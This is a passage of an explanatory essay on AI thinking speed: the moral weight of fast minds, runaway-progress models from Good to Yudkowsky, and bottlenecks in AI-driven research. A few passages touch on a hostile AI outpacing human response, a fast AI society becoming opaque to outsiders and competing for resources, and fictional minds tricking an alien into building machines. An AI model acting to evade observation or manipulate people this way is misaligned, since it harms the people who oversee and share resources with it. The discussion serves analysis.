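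Critch reported trying the argument on around 30 people and showing about half of them the film. Everyone seemed more thoughtful after hearing the comparison with plants, and those who saw the film seemed to spend much longer thinking up their own ideas of what could go wrong. These are one person's impressions of informal conversations, so they are weak evidence about whether the film made anyone's views more accurate.

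The film shows how slow people would look, but a machine that thinks 100 times faster cannot necessarily act 100 times faster. As another commenter pointed out, flying a drone at 100 times its usual speed would take at least 10,000 times the energy, and existing drones could not do it. A defender of the argument asked readers to imagine a war in which one side gets only four days a year. That handicap would be crushing, but the comparison overstates the advantage of thinking faster, because the side with four days also loses time to act.

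The film also encourages people to picture AI as a fast human, when it might understand the world quite differently. And it cannot show what goals the AI would have. Gardeners, for example, are much faster than plants but work to keep them alive. Speed explains why people might have little time to respond to a hostile AI, but not why the AI would be hostile. Critch agreed that speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for disaster, but thought it important in many scenarios.

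### Does a faster mind feel more?

If a fast mind can suffer, a minute of its pain might count for more than a minute of a person's. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed a principle of subjective rate of time, under which we should use an experience's subjective length whenever its length matters morally. For an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, a minute of pain by the clock would count as almost 17 hours.

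The principle is hard to deny for an exact emulation. Imagine an emulation with a headache, in a virtual room that runs at the same speed as its mind. In 3.6 seconds it goes through everything the original brain would have gone through in an hour, and afterwards it says its head hurt for an hour. If only clock time counted, moving it to a faster computer could reduce its suffering a thousandfold, even though the emulation would notice no difference.

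Animals are a harder case, because their brains differ from ours in much more than speed. *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* discusses evidence from the critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a blinking light begins to look steady. Some birds and insects can see flicker that people would notice only in a slow-motion recording. Healy and colleagues (2013) compared many vertebrates and found that smaller animals and animals with faster metabolisms tended to detect faster flicker. If flicker detection measured felt time directly, an animal that could follow twice as many flashes per second as a person would experience each second as two.

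Jason Schukraft's research encouraged Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, to consider flicker rates when estimating how much different animals' welfare should count. But Schukraft doubted that these rates were a reliable guide to how long experiences feel. They measure how finely an animal's vision divides up time, which need not determine the felt length of its experiences. For example, people can detect faster flicker in a bright light than in a dim one, but nobody thinks that brighter light makes a toothache feel longer.

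The philosopher Andreas Mogensen raises a deeper objection in *Welfare and felt duration* (2023). He accepts that it seems natural to measure a pain by how long it lasts for the one who feels it, but he argues that nobody has explained what subjective duration is in a way that makes this claim plausible.

Subjective duration is hard to explain. It may depend on how many distinct moments the mind divides an experience into, but a film at 60 frames a second is no longer than the same film at 30, and it is unclear why finer divisions should make a pain worse. If subjective duration is instead how long an experience seems, a dull hour in a waiting room can be longer than a busy hour full of thought, so more thinking does not always mean more felt time.

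Mogensen's objection is most damaging to comparisons of species based on a single measurement. The emulation with a headache is a stronger case for the principle, because all its mental processes speed up together, so nobody has to choose which one determines the pace. But even this case shows only that clock time gives odd results, and doesn't explain what should replace it.

### A world that jumps

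Language models don't fit the slow-motion picture well, because they compute only when somebody calls them. *Ultra Instinct* (2025) describes chat assistants as taking turns with the user, who sends some text and sees the reply begin about half a second later. Once the reply ends, the model does no more work on the conversation until the next message arrives. If the user took an hour for lunch, an emulation running at ten times human speed would experience ten hours of waiting, while a chatbot that writes at ten times human speed would experience none.

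An ordinary model also takes in nothing new while it writes. In the live game of Snake, the snake typically moved 21 squares while GPT-6.1-sol chose one action. The model received one description of the board before it began to think and another after it had finished, rather than seeing the moves in between in slow motion. If it were watching Bostrom's friend, it might see the teacup in the friend's hand and then the pieces on the carpet. The longer it reasoned, the more time would pass between the two observations.

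The model can't directly tell how long a user took to reply. The conversation looks the same after a minute or a month unless the software adds the time. The model also can't reliably judge elapsed time by how much it has written, because 10,000 tokens take 200 seconds at 50 tokens a second and about 13 seconds at 750, and the text is the same in both cases.

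## Would speed alone set off runaway progress?

A mind that thinks faster gets more work done in each calendar year. If it designs faster computers and then runs on them, it will finish each new design in less time than the last. Under some simple assumptions, this loop makes its speed infinite within a few years. The argument is easy to confuse with an older one, in which machines design better machines and speed hardly matters.

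### Good's intelligence explosion

The older argument for runaway progress appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). I. J. Good, a British statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

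Good expected computers to send pulses about a million times as often as the brain does, but doubted that this would be enough. The brain's billions of neurons work in parallel on a scale no computer of the time approached, so he thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too. He added that a machine might need less parallelism than the brain, since the brain may need some of its neurons only to make up for the unreliability of others.

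The main problem with Good's argument is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy illustrates this with chess. For more than 30 years, computing power and algorithms improved exponentially, but the ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line.

How discouraging this is depends on the scale. A 400-point lead gives the stronger player odds of about ten to one, so a linear rise in ratings means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) shows how a choice of scale can also make steady progress look explosive. In its example, a chess program's skill, I, rises steadily towards 1, which stands for perfect play. If skill is reported as 1/(1 − I) instead of I, the score goes to infinity, even though nothing dramatic happens when the program reaches perfect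 play. Good's argument depends on how much better each machine is at designing the next one, and chess ratings can't show that because chess programs don't design their successors.

### Solomonoff's growing research community

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) estimated the timing of this process. He imagined machines as capable as human computer scientists. He assumed that the price of computing halves every four years and that this pace depends on how many scientists are at work. Adding as many artificial scientists as there were human ones would therefore cut the halving time to two years. Cheaper computing would then allow more artificial scientists, who would lower its price still faster.

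His model has two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the research community and x is the computing power a dollar buys, and both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on artificial scientists. If R is 0.1, a year's spending at the starting price buys the equivalent of a tenth of the human research community. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733 so that x doubles every four years as long as c stays at 1.

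In Solomonoff's equations, the community becomes infinite at a definite date for any positive R. This takes about 4½ years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1, and 21½ years if R is 0.01, so spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that date, but he still thought the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years when R is 0.1.

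For that forecast to hold, the equations would have to stay accurate almost until the moment Solomonoff expected them to fail. With R at 0.1, they predict that the community reaches ten times its original size only about a year before the infinite point, and a hundred times only six weeks before.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits Solomonoff with the argument for runaway growth in speed, but Solomonoff's equations describe growth in the number of scientists, as parallel copies. They assume that doubling the number of scientists doubles the rate of progress. Solomonoff later thought this assumption might be too pessimistic. Human scientists can share ideas only through speech and writing, but the parts of one large machine could exchange them quickly and in full detail, so doubling the machine's size might more than double its output.

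### Four years to infinity

Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996) applied the same loop to the speed of each mind in an essay called *Staring Into the Singularity*. In this sense, a singularity is a point at which some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. Yudkowsky started from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years, and asked what would happen if AIs did the research. If a doubling takes two years of work, AIs that think at human speed need two calendar years for the first one. They then think twice as fast and do the next two years' work in one year, the next in six months, and so on. The total time in years is

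T = 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …

Halving every term gives the same series without the 2 at the front, so T/2 = T − 2. This gives T = 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

After n doublings, 4/2ⁿ years remain. After ten doublings, the AIs are about a thousand times faster and 34 hours remain. After twenty, they are a million times faster and two minutes remain.

Progress would run away only when measured in calendar time. The AIs themselves would see no acceleration, because every doubling would take them two subjective years, the same time it took human engineers.

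The weakest step is the assumption that two calendar years of progress in the chip industry equal two years of thinking. During those years engineers also ran tests and built factories, and their computers kept improving. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a later post by Yudkowsky, asks how much progress would slow down if engineers at the chip maker Intel had to use computers from 1998, or speed up if they had computers from ten years in the future. The pace would not change in proportion to the computers' speed in either case.

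A defender of the speed argument can fairly reply that Intel's engineers would still think at the usual speed, whereas in the argument the engineers speed up along with their tools. But this leaves open how much the two years would shrink. As Chalmers notes, the 1996 essay predicted a singularity by 2021, and its web page is now labeled "obsolete". Yudkowsky no longer endorses its argument from hardware trends.

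### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose that each doubling takes more work than the last, because engineers find the easy improvements first. If the work grows by a factor of r each time, each calendar interval is r/2 times as long as the one before, and the total is 4/(2 − r) years. With r = 1.5 the infinite point moves from four years to eight, and with r = 1.9 it moves to 40. At r = 2 the extra speed exactly offsets the extra work, so every doubling takes two calendar years. Above 2, progress slows down. The runaway still happens if the work rises by a fixed amount each time. For example, doublings that take 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on years of work add up to eight calendar years.

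Suppose instead that part of each doubling takes the same calendar time however fast the designers think, as building a factory might. If this part is 2.4 months of the original two years, the time between doublings shrinks towards 2.4 months. Speed never becomes infinite, but it ends up doubling five times a year.

Finally, physics may limit computing speed. Hutter expects the laws of physics to rule out a true singularity, but he thinks today's computers are so far from the limits that reaching them would still transform the world. A limit also would not slow the doublings that come before it.

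| | Ten doublings (about 1,000 times faster) | Twenty doublings (about a million times faster) | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years of work per doubling | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | Infinite speed after 4 years |
| Work grows 1.5 times per doubling | 7.5 years | 8.0 years | Infinite speed after 8 years |
| Work grows 2 times | 20 years | 40 years | A doubling every 2 years |
| Work grows 2.5 times | 67 years | 686 years | Ever slower doublings |
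| 2.4 months of each doubling are fixed | 5.6 years | 7.6 years | A doubling every 2.4 months |
| Physics stops speed at 1,024 times | 4.0 years | Never | No change after 4 years |

Any fixed delay, even one day per doubling, keeps speed from becoming infinite in a finite time, and so does any physical limit. But if minds became a thousand times faster in under six years, it would still look like a runaway to everyone living through it. Only a large obstacle would prevent that. If 1.8 of the original two years for each doubling are fixed, for example, ten doublings take more than 18 years, barely less than the 20 they would take without feedback.

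### Faster and smarter together

Chalmers treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, but he argues that they work well together. Suppose that in two subjective years each machine can produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Then infinitely many generations fit into four calendar years, and speed and intelligence both grow without limit.

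Progress in this example is fast mainly because computing speed keeps doubling. At 10% per generation, a hundredfold increase in intelligence takes 49 generations. If every generation took two calendar years, that would be 98 years. With the doublings of speed, the same increase takes just under four years.

Speed cannot sustain runaway progress, however, if the gains in intelligence shrink quickly. Chalmers considers a series in which a 10% improvement leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain never exceeds about 21%, no matter how many generations there are or how soon they arrive. He therefore thinks much depends on his "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

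The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answers that his argument defines each step as at least as large as the first. This meets the logical objection but leaves open whether machines can keep taking steps of that size, and Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument that they can. His evidence is that small differences in ability seem to make large differences to what people design, as when Alan Turing, unlike an average person, helped bring about the computer. One famous inventor is weak evidence, because many people of similar ability invented nothing comparable.

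His other answer does not depend on the thesis. He argues that even if machines could never be much more intelligent than people, speed and numbers might take them nearly as far. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, and thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. Fitting five years of thought into a second requires a speed-up of about 158 million times. The Manhattan Project is an awkward example, though, because much of its effort went into building plants and producing uranium and plutonium, which fast thinking could not do in a second.

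### What insiders and outsiders would notice

Hutter asks who could observe such an explosion. He imagines a society of software minds, the insiders, living in a virtual world on ever more powerful computers. The outsiders are ordinary people whose brains run at the usual speed.

What the insiders notice depends on how they use the extra computing power. If it speeds up their minds and their virtual world equally, they notice no change within that world. A clock on a virtual wall ticks a thousand times faster, but the person looking at it also thinks a thousand times faster and still counts 60 ticks to the minute. They could detect the change only by looking at the outside world, where people would seem slower but no less intelligent. If the power speeds up only their minds, they get less new information per thought but have more time to consider it, which should improve their decisions up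 to some limit. If it is used to add inhabitants, nobody thinks faster, but the larger society may invent more each calendar year.

Outsiders would see the society speed up, and for a while they could record it and play it back slowly. But at a thousand times human speed, an hour of events would take about six weeks to watch. Eventually their equipment would not keep up, and they could measure only coarse properties of the system, as a physicist measures the temperature of a gas. Hutter adds that the insiders would have good reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise. If the insiders also kept taking over more matter to build computers, outsiders would have the more urgent problem of competing with them for resources.

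Hutter concludes that computing speed could explode without anyone observing an intelligence explosion. Insiders might feel that progress was normal, and outsiders might see only noise. This result is weaker than it sounds because outsiders could learn something about the insiders' abilities without following their thoughts, just as people who could not have designed an aircraft can still see that it flies.

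In his reply, Chalmers also expects both groups to notice more than Hutter suggests. Even a society that stayed inside its computers would probably affect the world outside. Insiders could compare themselves with processes that had not sped up, and better algorithms would change their thinking in ways that extra speed would not. Hutter had called his scenarios caricatures and mentioned the window, so the two mainly disagree about how evenly everything would accelerate.

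The speedup could hardly be even for minds that keep building faster computers, because the factories are outside the virtual world. If 2.4 months of each doubling can't be shortened, then after ten doublings the minds would spend less than two subjective years designing each new computer and about 205 subjective years waiting for it to arrive.

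## What would a faster mind still have to wait for?

Most projects that involve more than thinking, such as building a new computer, include steps that a faster mind can't speed up. How much a faster mind shortens a project depends largely on how long those steps take.

### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. The rule that bears his name applies to any job. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and a share p of the work becomes s times faster. That share now takes p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p, so the whole project runs

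1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster.

Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. A mind that runs 50 times faster does the thinking in about nine weeks, but the experiments still take a year. The project finishes in 1.18 years instead of ten, which is about 8.5 times faster. Even an infinitely fast mind would have to wait that year for the experiments, so the project can never run more than ten times faster.

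| Share of the work that speeds up | That share runs 10 times faster | 50 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 34 | 91 | 100 |

At high speeds, cutting the wait saves more time than thinking faster. In the ten-year project, going from 50 to 100 times human speed saves about five weeks, while halving the wait saves six months.

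The formula assumes that the project keeps the same steps, but a fast mind could change them. If doing twice as much thinking halved the number of experiments needed, the project would take 0.86 years. This is 11.6 times faster than the original project and exceeds the formula's limit of ten. Much of the disagreement about fast AI is over how often thinking can replace slow steps.

### What keeps its own pace

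In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, the research group Epoch AI examined 14 tasks that an occupational survey lists for medical scientists. It judged that only six, such as writing articles and grant applications, need abstract reasoning alone. If all 14 took equal time and only those six sped up, the work could never go more than 1.75 times faster. That limit is probably too low, because one of the other eight tasks is planning and directing studies, which an AI that could manage a long project would also speed up.

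Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives rough times for the physical work in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and studies of people often take years or even decades. Chip factories and large power plants also commonly take years to build. To a mind at 50 times human speed, such waits would seem very long:

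| Step | Time on the clock | Subjective time at 50 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Growing a cell culture | 2 weeks | about 2 years |
| An animal experiment | 6 months | 25 years |
| A clinical trial, or building a chip factory | 3 years | 150 years |

AI could shorten some of these steps by doing more than research. Epoch AI notes that AI could help produce chips faster, but only if companies used it throughout the chip supply chain, and probably in the industries that supply it. Until then, AI researchers who need more computing power for their experiments have to wait for it.

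A faster mind would sometimes have to wait for data. Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that a superintelligence would do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. It would also have to wait for people to approve trials, change laws or give up habits. Amodei gives the examples of nuclear power and supersonic flight, which worked but were held back by regulation or misplaced fears.

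### "Thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, made the best-known version of this objection in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium. Thinkism is his name for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. Kelly imagines an AI smarter than any human appearing in 2045 and says that "not much" would happen the next day.

Kelly was replying to a scenario in which such an AI works out how proteins fold within hours, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, and two days later has the parts of a tiny self-assembling machine. He objects that thinking can't replace collecting data. He argues that nobody can hurry a cell's metabolism, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He does expect AI to speed up science, but often only as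 fast as experiments and physical processes allow.

Protein folding has since proved a good test of his view. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program, predicts the shapes of many proteins without a new experiment for each, which has replaced a great deal of slow work. But it learned to do so from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

Kelly probably underestimates how much people could still discover from what they already know. Amodei's example is CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists knew of it in the 1980s but took about 25 more years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. They spent some of that time on experiments to learn how it worked, so a faster thinker could not have saved all of it.

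### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei's forecast is far more optimistic than Kelly's, though he accepts most of the same limits. He assumes millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects them to make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, about a tenfold speedup.

He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology, and that they depend more on talent than on long experiments. He points out that the same few researchers often make several of them. This is some evidence that talent matters, but successful researchers also attract more money and better-equipped laboratories, which could also explain their repeated discoveries.

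Amodei is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, but he is open to the idea of 1,000 years in five to ten, even though both would be at least a hundredfold acceleration. The difference is that more copies of an AI would let laboratories run more lines of research in parallel, but a single line may still need several rounds of experiments, each building on the last. Ten years leaves time for those rounds, but one year may not.

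Amodei thinks clinical trials would be faster if drugs were better. To detect an effect half as large, a trial needs roughly four times as many patients, so a cancer drug that adds a few months of life requires a huge trial. The mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 worked very well and received approval in nine months. But even a large effect can't be measured quickly if it takes a long time to appear. Amodei thinks AI might double the human lifespan within the five to ten years he forecasts, but he concedes that people might not know by then that it had done so.

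Critics disagree with Amodei from both sides. The Marginal Revolution post *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) predicts slower progress because human failings, institutions and laws will get in the way more than he allows. In a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader asks how anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of his bottlenecks. Nobody can, but Amodei's forecast doesn't require that confidence. He already assumes that AI will get around many obstacles, and his forecast fails only if AI does so much faster than he expects.

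### Fewer experiments, or more at once

Suppose a biologist knows that one of 1,000 genes causes a disease, and each experiment takes two weeks. Testing the genes one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average, or 19 years. If one experiment can test a whole group of genes, the biologist can test half of them, then half of those that remain, and so on. That takes ten experiments, or 20 weeks. With a thousand laboratories, the biologist could test every gene separately at the same time and finish in two weeks.

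Better choices and parallel work can therefore save years, but both have limits. On average, a yes-or-no result can rule out at most half of the possibilities, however cleverly the experiment was chosen. Biological results are also noisy, so researchers have to repeat experiments, and halving fails if the disease needs two genes that end up in different groups. Parallel work needs laboratories, equipment and staff, and it can't answer a question that nobody thinks of until the first results arrive.

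Simulation might replace laboratory experiments entirely. Kelly replies that people would still have to test the simulation against the real process, which would take as long as that process does. This delay matters less if researchers can use one well-tested simulation to answer thousands of questions. However, the simulation is least trustworthy for drugs or diseases unlike those used to test it, and those are the cases where researchers would most like to rely on it.

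In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially, so prediction improves very slowly with effort. If an error doubles every day, measurements 1,000 times more precise extend the forecast by only ten days.

### Learning physics from a falling apple

Yudkowsky thinks people greatly underestimate how much a mind could learn from the data it has. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the stars begin to flicker in a pattern, sending one bit a second to an Earth where the average IQ is 140. After six weeks, people have a grid of about four million bits. The next grid comes ten years later. The grids are frames of a film of another universe, and by the third, physicists have worked out much of that universe's physics.

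Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might not yet prefer it to Newton's theory.

Thinking of a theory is only part of the work. For an apple falling on Earth, the two theories make almost identical predictions, and no ordinary webcam could detect the difference. Astronomers had to look for it elsewhere, for example in Mercury's orbit and in starlight passing close to the Sun. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody can learn about a quantity from data that has no correlation with it. His example also comes from physics, where a few short equations explain a great deal. A cell, by contrast, is the product of billions of years of accidents, and many of its details probably can't be deduced from simple laws.

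The story also depends on an enormous amount of thought. People have ten years to study each frame, and by the end they have lived through half a billion years while three days passed for the aliens. They are thinking about 60 billion times faster. A civilization that thought at 50 times human speed would need ten weeks to do ten years of study on each frame.

Even these people need outside help. They learn much of the aliens' physics by reading about the aliens' experiments. To build anything, they send orders to alien laboratories and trick an alien into mixing the vials that arrive in the mail. The people can act at something like their own speed only after the resulting machines have built better machines.

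### A proof and a protein

Two results that OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 show how much the need for outside tests varies between fields. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models produced the proof on October 18 and had a version in Lean the next day, according to Yang (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the Lean language, so both the discovery and the check were computation that faster computers could speed up.

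Publication took another week, during which OpenAI consulted outside experts about how to release the result. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the company calls such manuscripts "raw research data" that people still have to turn into understanding. That could take much longer than finding the proofs. Earlier in October, OpenAI had released 372 other mathematical results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of them, but had no doubt that some uses would follow if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas. AI models might also do the work of understanding them, which would shorten the wait.

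The other result was a set of designs for small proteins that bind to particular targets in the body. GPT-6.2 designed their shapes, and specialised programs helped to choose the candidates. A partner company, Onava, then had to make 322 of the proteins and test them. Only 35, about 11%, bound to their targets, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026). Eighteen of those bound to one target, and only one bound to another.

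OpenAI could use Lean to check that a proof was correct, but no program could reliably predict which 35 proteins would bind. Binding is also only the first requirement for a drug. Researchers still have to test whether a protein attaches to anything else, remains stable, has the intended effect and is safe.

Testing many designs at once makes up for much of the uncertainty about which ones will work. If each design has an 11% chance of working, independently of the others, a batch of 20 has about a 90% chance of containing at least one that works. Better models could make the batches smaller, but producing the proteins and running the later tests would still take just as long.

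Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes a third project, which falls between these two. Thousands of AI agents analysed data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. They could work that fast because scientists had already done the experiments. The agents proposed biological mechanisms that might explain the data, and scientists now have to test those mechanisms at the usual pace.

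### Can AI improve without leaving the data centre?

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed argues that AI research faces these delays too, even though an AI can write and test its successor's code on the same computers. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects AI systems that improve themselves in isolation to keep raising their scores on their own tests without getting much better at most things people want done.

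Reed thinks models become good at what they can practise. Programming suits them because the code they learn from is the work itself. For closing a business deal or negotiating a ceasefire, the internet mostly has descriptions and advice, which is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example doesn't help a model if it has no examples of the work itself.

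Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because the AI researchers could not check whether success in it was real. Even programming tests can mislead. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a test based on real programming problems. For products, the necessary information may not exist yet, since customers reveal what they want partly by choosing among things already on sale.

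The argument is convincing for business and politics but weak for mathematics, where a proof checker provides reliable feedback inside the data centre. It also assumes that skills transfer poorly between fields. The protein designs are some evidence against that, because a general-purpose model produced them, although finding out how many worked required laboratory tests.

Companies can collect feedback from many users at once, so the need for feedback may not slow progress much in some skills. When a model answers customers' questions, it can be clear within minutes whether their problems were solved. But when a model advises on a company's strategy, it may take years to see whether the advice was good, and running more copies of the model would not shorten that wait.

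## How much would faster AI researchers speed up AI progress?

AI researchers run most of their experiments on computers, so they rarely have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover, but training runs still take time and researchers share a limited supply of chips. If AI systems took over the research and thought 50 times faster than people, they would have only a fiftieth as much computing power for each subjective hour of work. Forecasters disagree about how much this would hold them back.

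Forecasters usually state their forecasts as a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. The multiplier normally covers better algorithms and data but not the growing supply of chips. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* attributes about half of AI's progress since 2020 to better algorithms. On that estimate, if algorithms improved ten times faster while the supply of chips stayed the same, overall AI progress would be about five times faster.

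### Fifty times the speed or fifty times the workers

A common formula for the effective amount of research labour is

L = s × N^λ

where s is the speed of each worker, N is the number of workers, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. It is below 1 because people or programs working side by side duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.3, having 50 times as many workers gives 50^0.3, or about 3.2 times as much effective labour. Making the original workers 50 times faster gives 50 times as much. If λ is 0.7, the extra workers are worth considerably more, about 15 times the original labour, but still much less than the extra speed.

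The value of λ also affects how a company should use its chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* considers 1,000 hypothetical chips from 2027 running a very large model. They could run about 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second if the connections between chips were fast enough. The slow copies would write about 15 times as much text in total. But if λ is 0.3, the fast copies would do almost five times as much effective research as the slow ones. If λ is 0.7, the slow copies would do more than twice as much as the fast ones. The two arrangements would do the same amount when λ is about 0.56.

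The formula probably overstates how much large workforces help, because it implies that a company could make research go as fast as it liked by adding workers. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, installing and testing improvements. Trammell therefore proposes a limit on how many workers a project can usefully employ at any time. Better ways to divide and recombine work, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents, would raise the limit. Faster workers could finish the thinking in each round sooner but would still have to wait for the tests.

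### The ceiling when computing power is fixed

Economists often use a "constant elasticity of substitution" formula to combine two inputs that can partly replace each other. With equal weights, it is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is the computing power available for research, L is effective labour, and Y is the pace of software progress. All three start at 1. The exponent ρ describes how easily labour can replace computing power. When ρ is negative, progress needs both, and extra labour eventually stops helping. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and Y approaches 2^(−1/ρ).

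At ρ = −1 this is the same as Amdahl's law for a project in which half the work speeds up, so progress can never more than double in speed. The table shows the pace for two increases in labour and the ceiling for unlimited labour. The 162-fold increase comes from having 50 times as many workers, each 50 times as fast, when λ is 0.3.

| Exponent ρ | 10 times the labour | 162 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
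|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.8 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 9.2 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 12.7 | No ceiling |

The ceilings differ far more than the figures for a finite workforce do. At ρ = −0.2, a workforce with 162 times the labour reaches only about a fifth of the ceiling. Most of its gain comes from speed. Making the original researchers 50 times faster would make progress 4.9 times faster, while hiring 50 times as many at the original speed would make it only 1.7 times faster.

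Researchers at Epoch AI used a formula of this kind to argue that a shortage of computing power would soon stop AI from speeding up its own development. They had no estimate of ρ for AI research, so they pointed to a study of American manufacturing that implies a value of about −0.4. At that value, AI progress could reach at most about six times its current pace.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, replied in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). He reports that economists' estimates of ρ in other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, with ceilings between about 2 and 100, but gives reasons not to rely on them. The estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of workers to equipment varied only about twofold, whereas AI could increase research labour by many factors of ten. They measure the effect of more workers, but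 not of faster or more intelligent ones. They also tend to cover short periods. Over longer periods, companies find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and fast AI researchers might do this in days or weeks.

Davidson also thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible, because a huge AI workforce could design better experiments, stop failed ones early and improve every piece of software. This is a judgement about the point in dispute, although Davidson discussed it with AI researchers. Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that the exact value makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But it seems to matter sooner. Under the formula, a thousand times the labour makes progress about 10 times faster at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times faster at ρ = 0.

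### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, try to estimate the speed-up without choosing an exponent. Ryan Greenblatt, the main author, asks readers to compare three imaginary AI companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
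| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading company that has hired quickly | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think and work so fast that they experience 50 years in one calendar year. It has 10 million chips, like NormalCorp, but the table shows 200,000 because the chips do only a fiftieth as much computing in each subjective year.

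Greenblatt expects that NormalCorp would probably need no more than about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp has the same 50-fold increase in time, a larger increase in staff and another improvement in quality, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold. Greenblatt's best guess is 20-fold. With ρ = 0, the formula above gives a speedup of at most 12.7 times from speed and numbers alone, so a 20-fold speedup would also require better researchers or a more favourable exponent.

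The 50-fold speed includes more than faster thinking. A factor of three comes from AI systems working around the clock, and a further allowance covers better coordination and passing easy tasks to weaker models. The AI would therefore have to think at most about 17 times faster than a person. Leading models already write at roughly that speed, but they are not yet as good as the world's best researchers.

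The argument works only if gaining labour helps about as much as losing it hurts, and Greenblatt discusses several reasons why it might not. People need time to settle into a project, so a week may be too short for them to do much. SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, whereas AutomatedCorp mostly brings the others up to their level, which may matter less. Extra workers also help less as their number grows. Greenblatt allows for this by giving SlowCorp only a fifth of NormalCorp's staff while giving AutomatedCorp 50 times as many. The cut and the increase are equivalent if λ is 0.7 for the cut and 0.3 for the increase.

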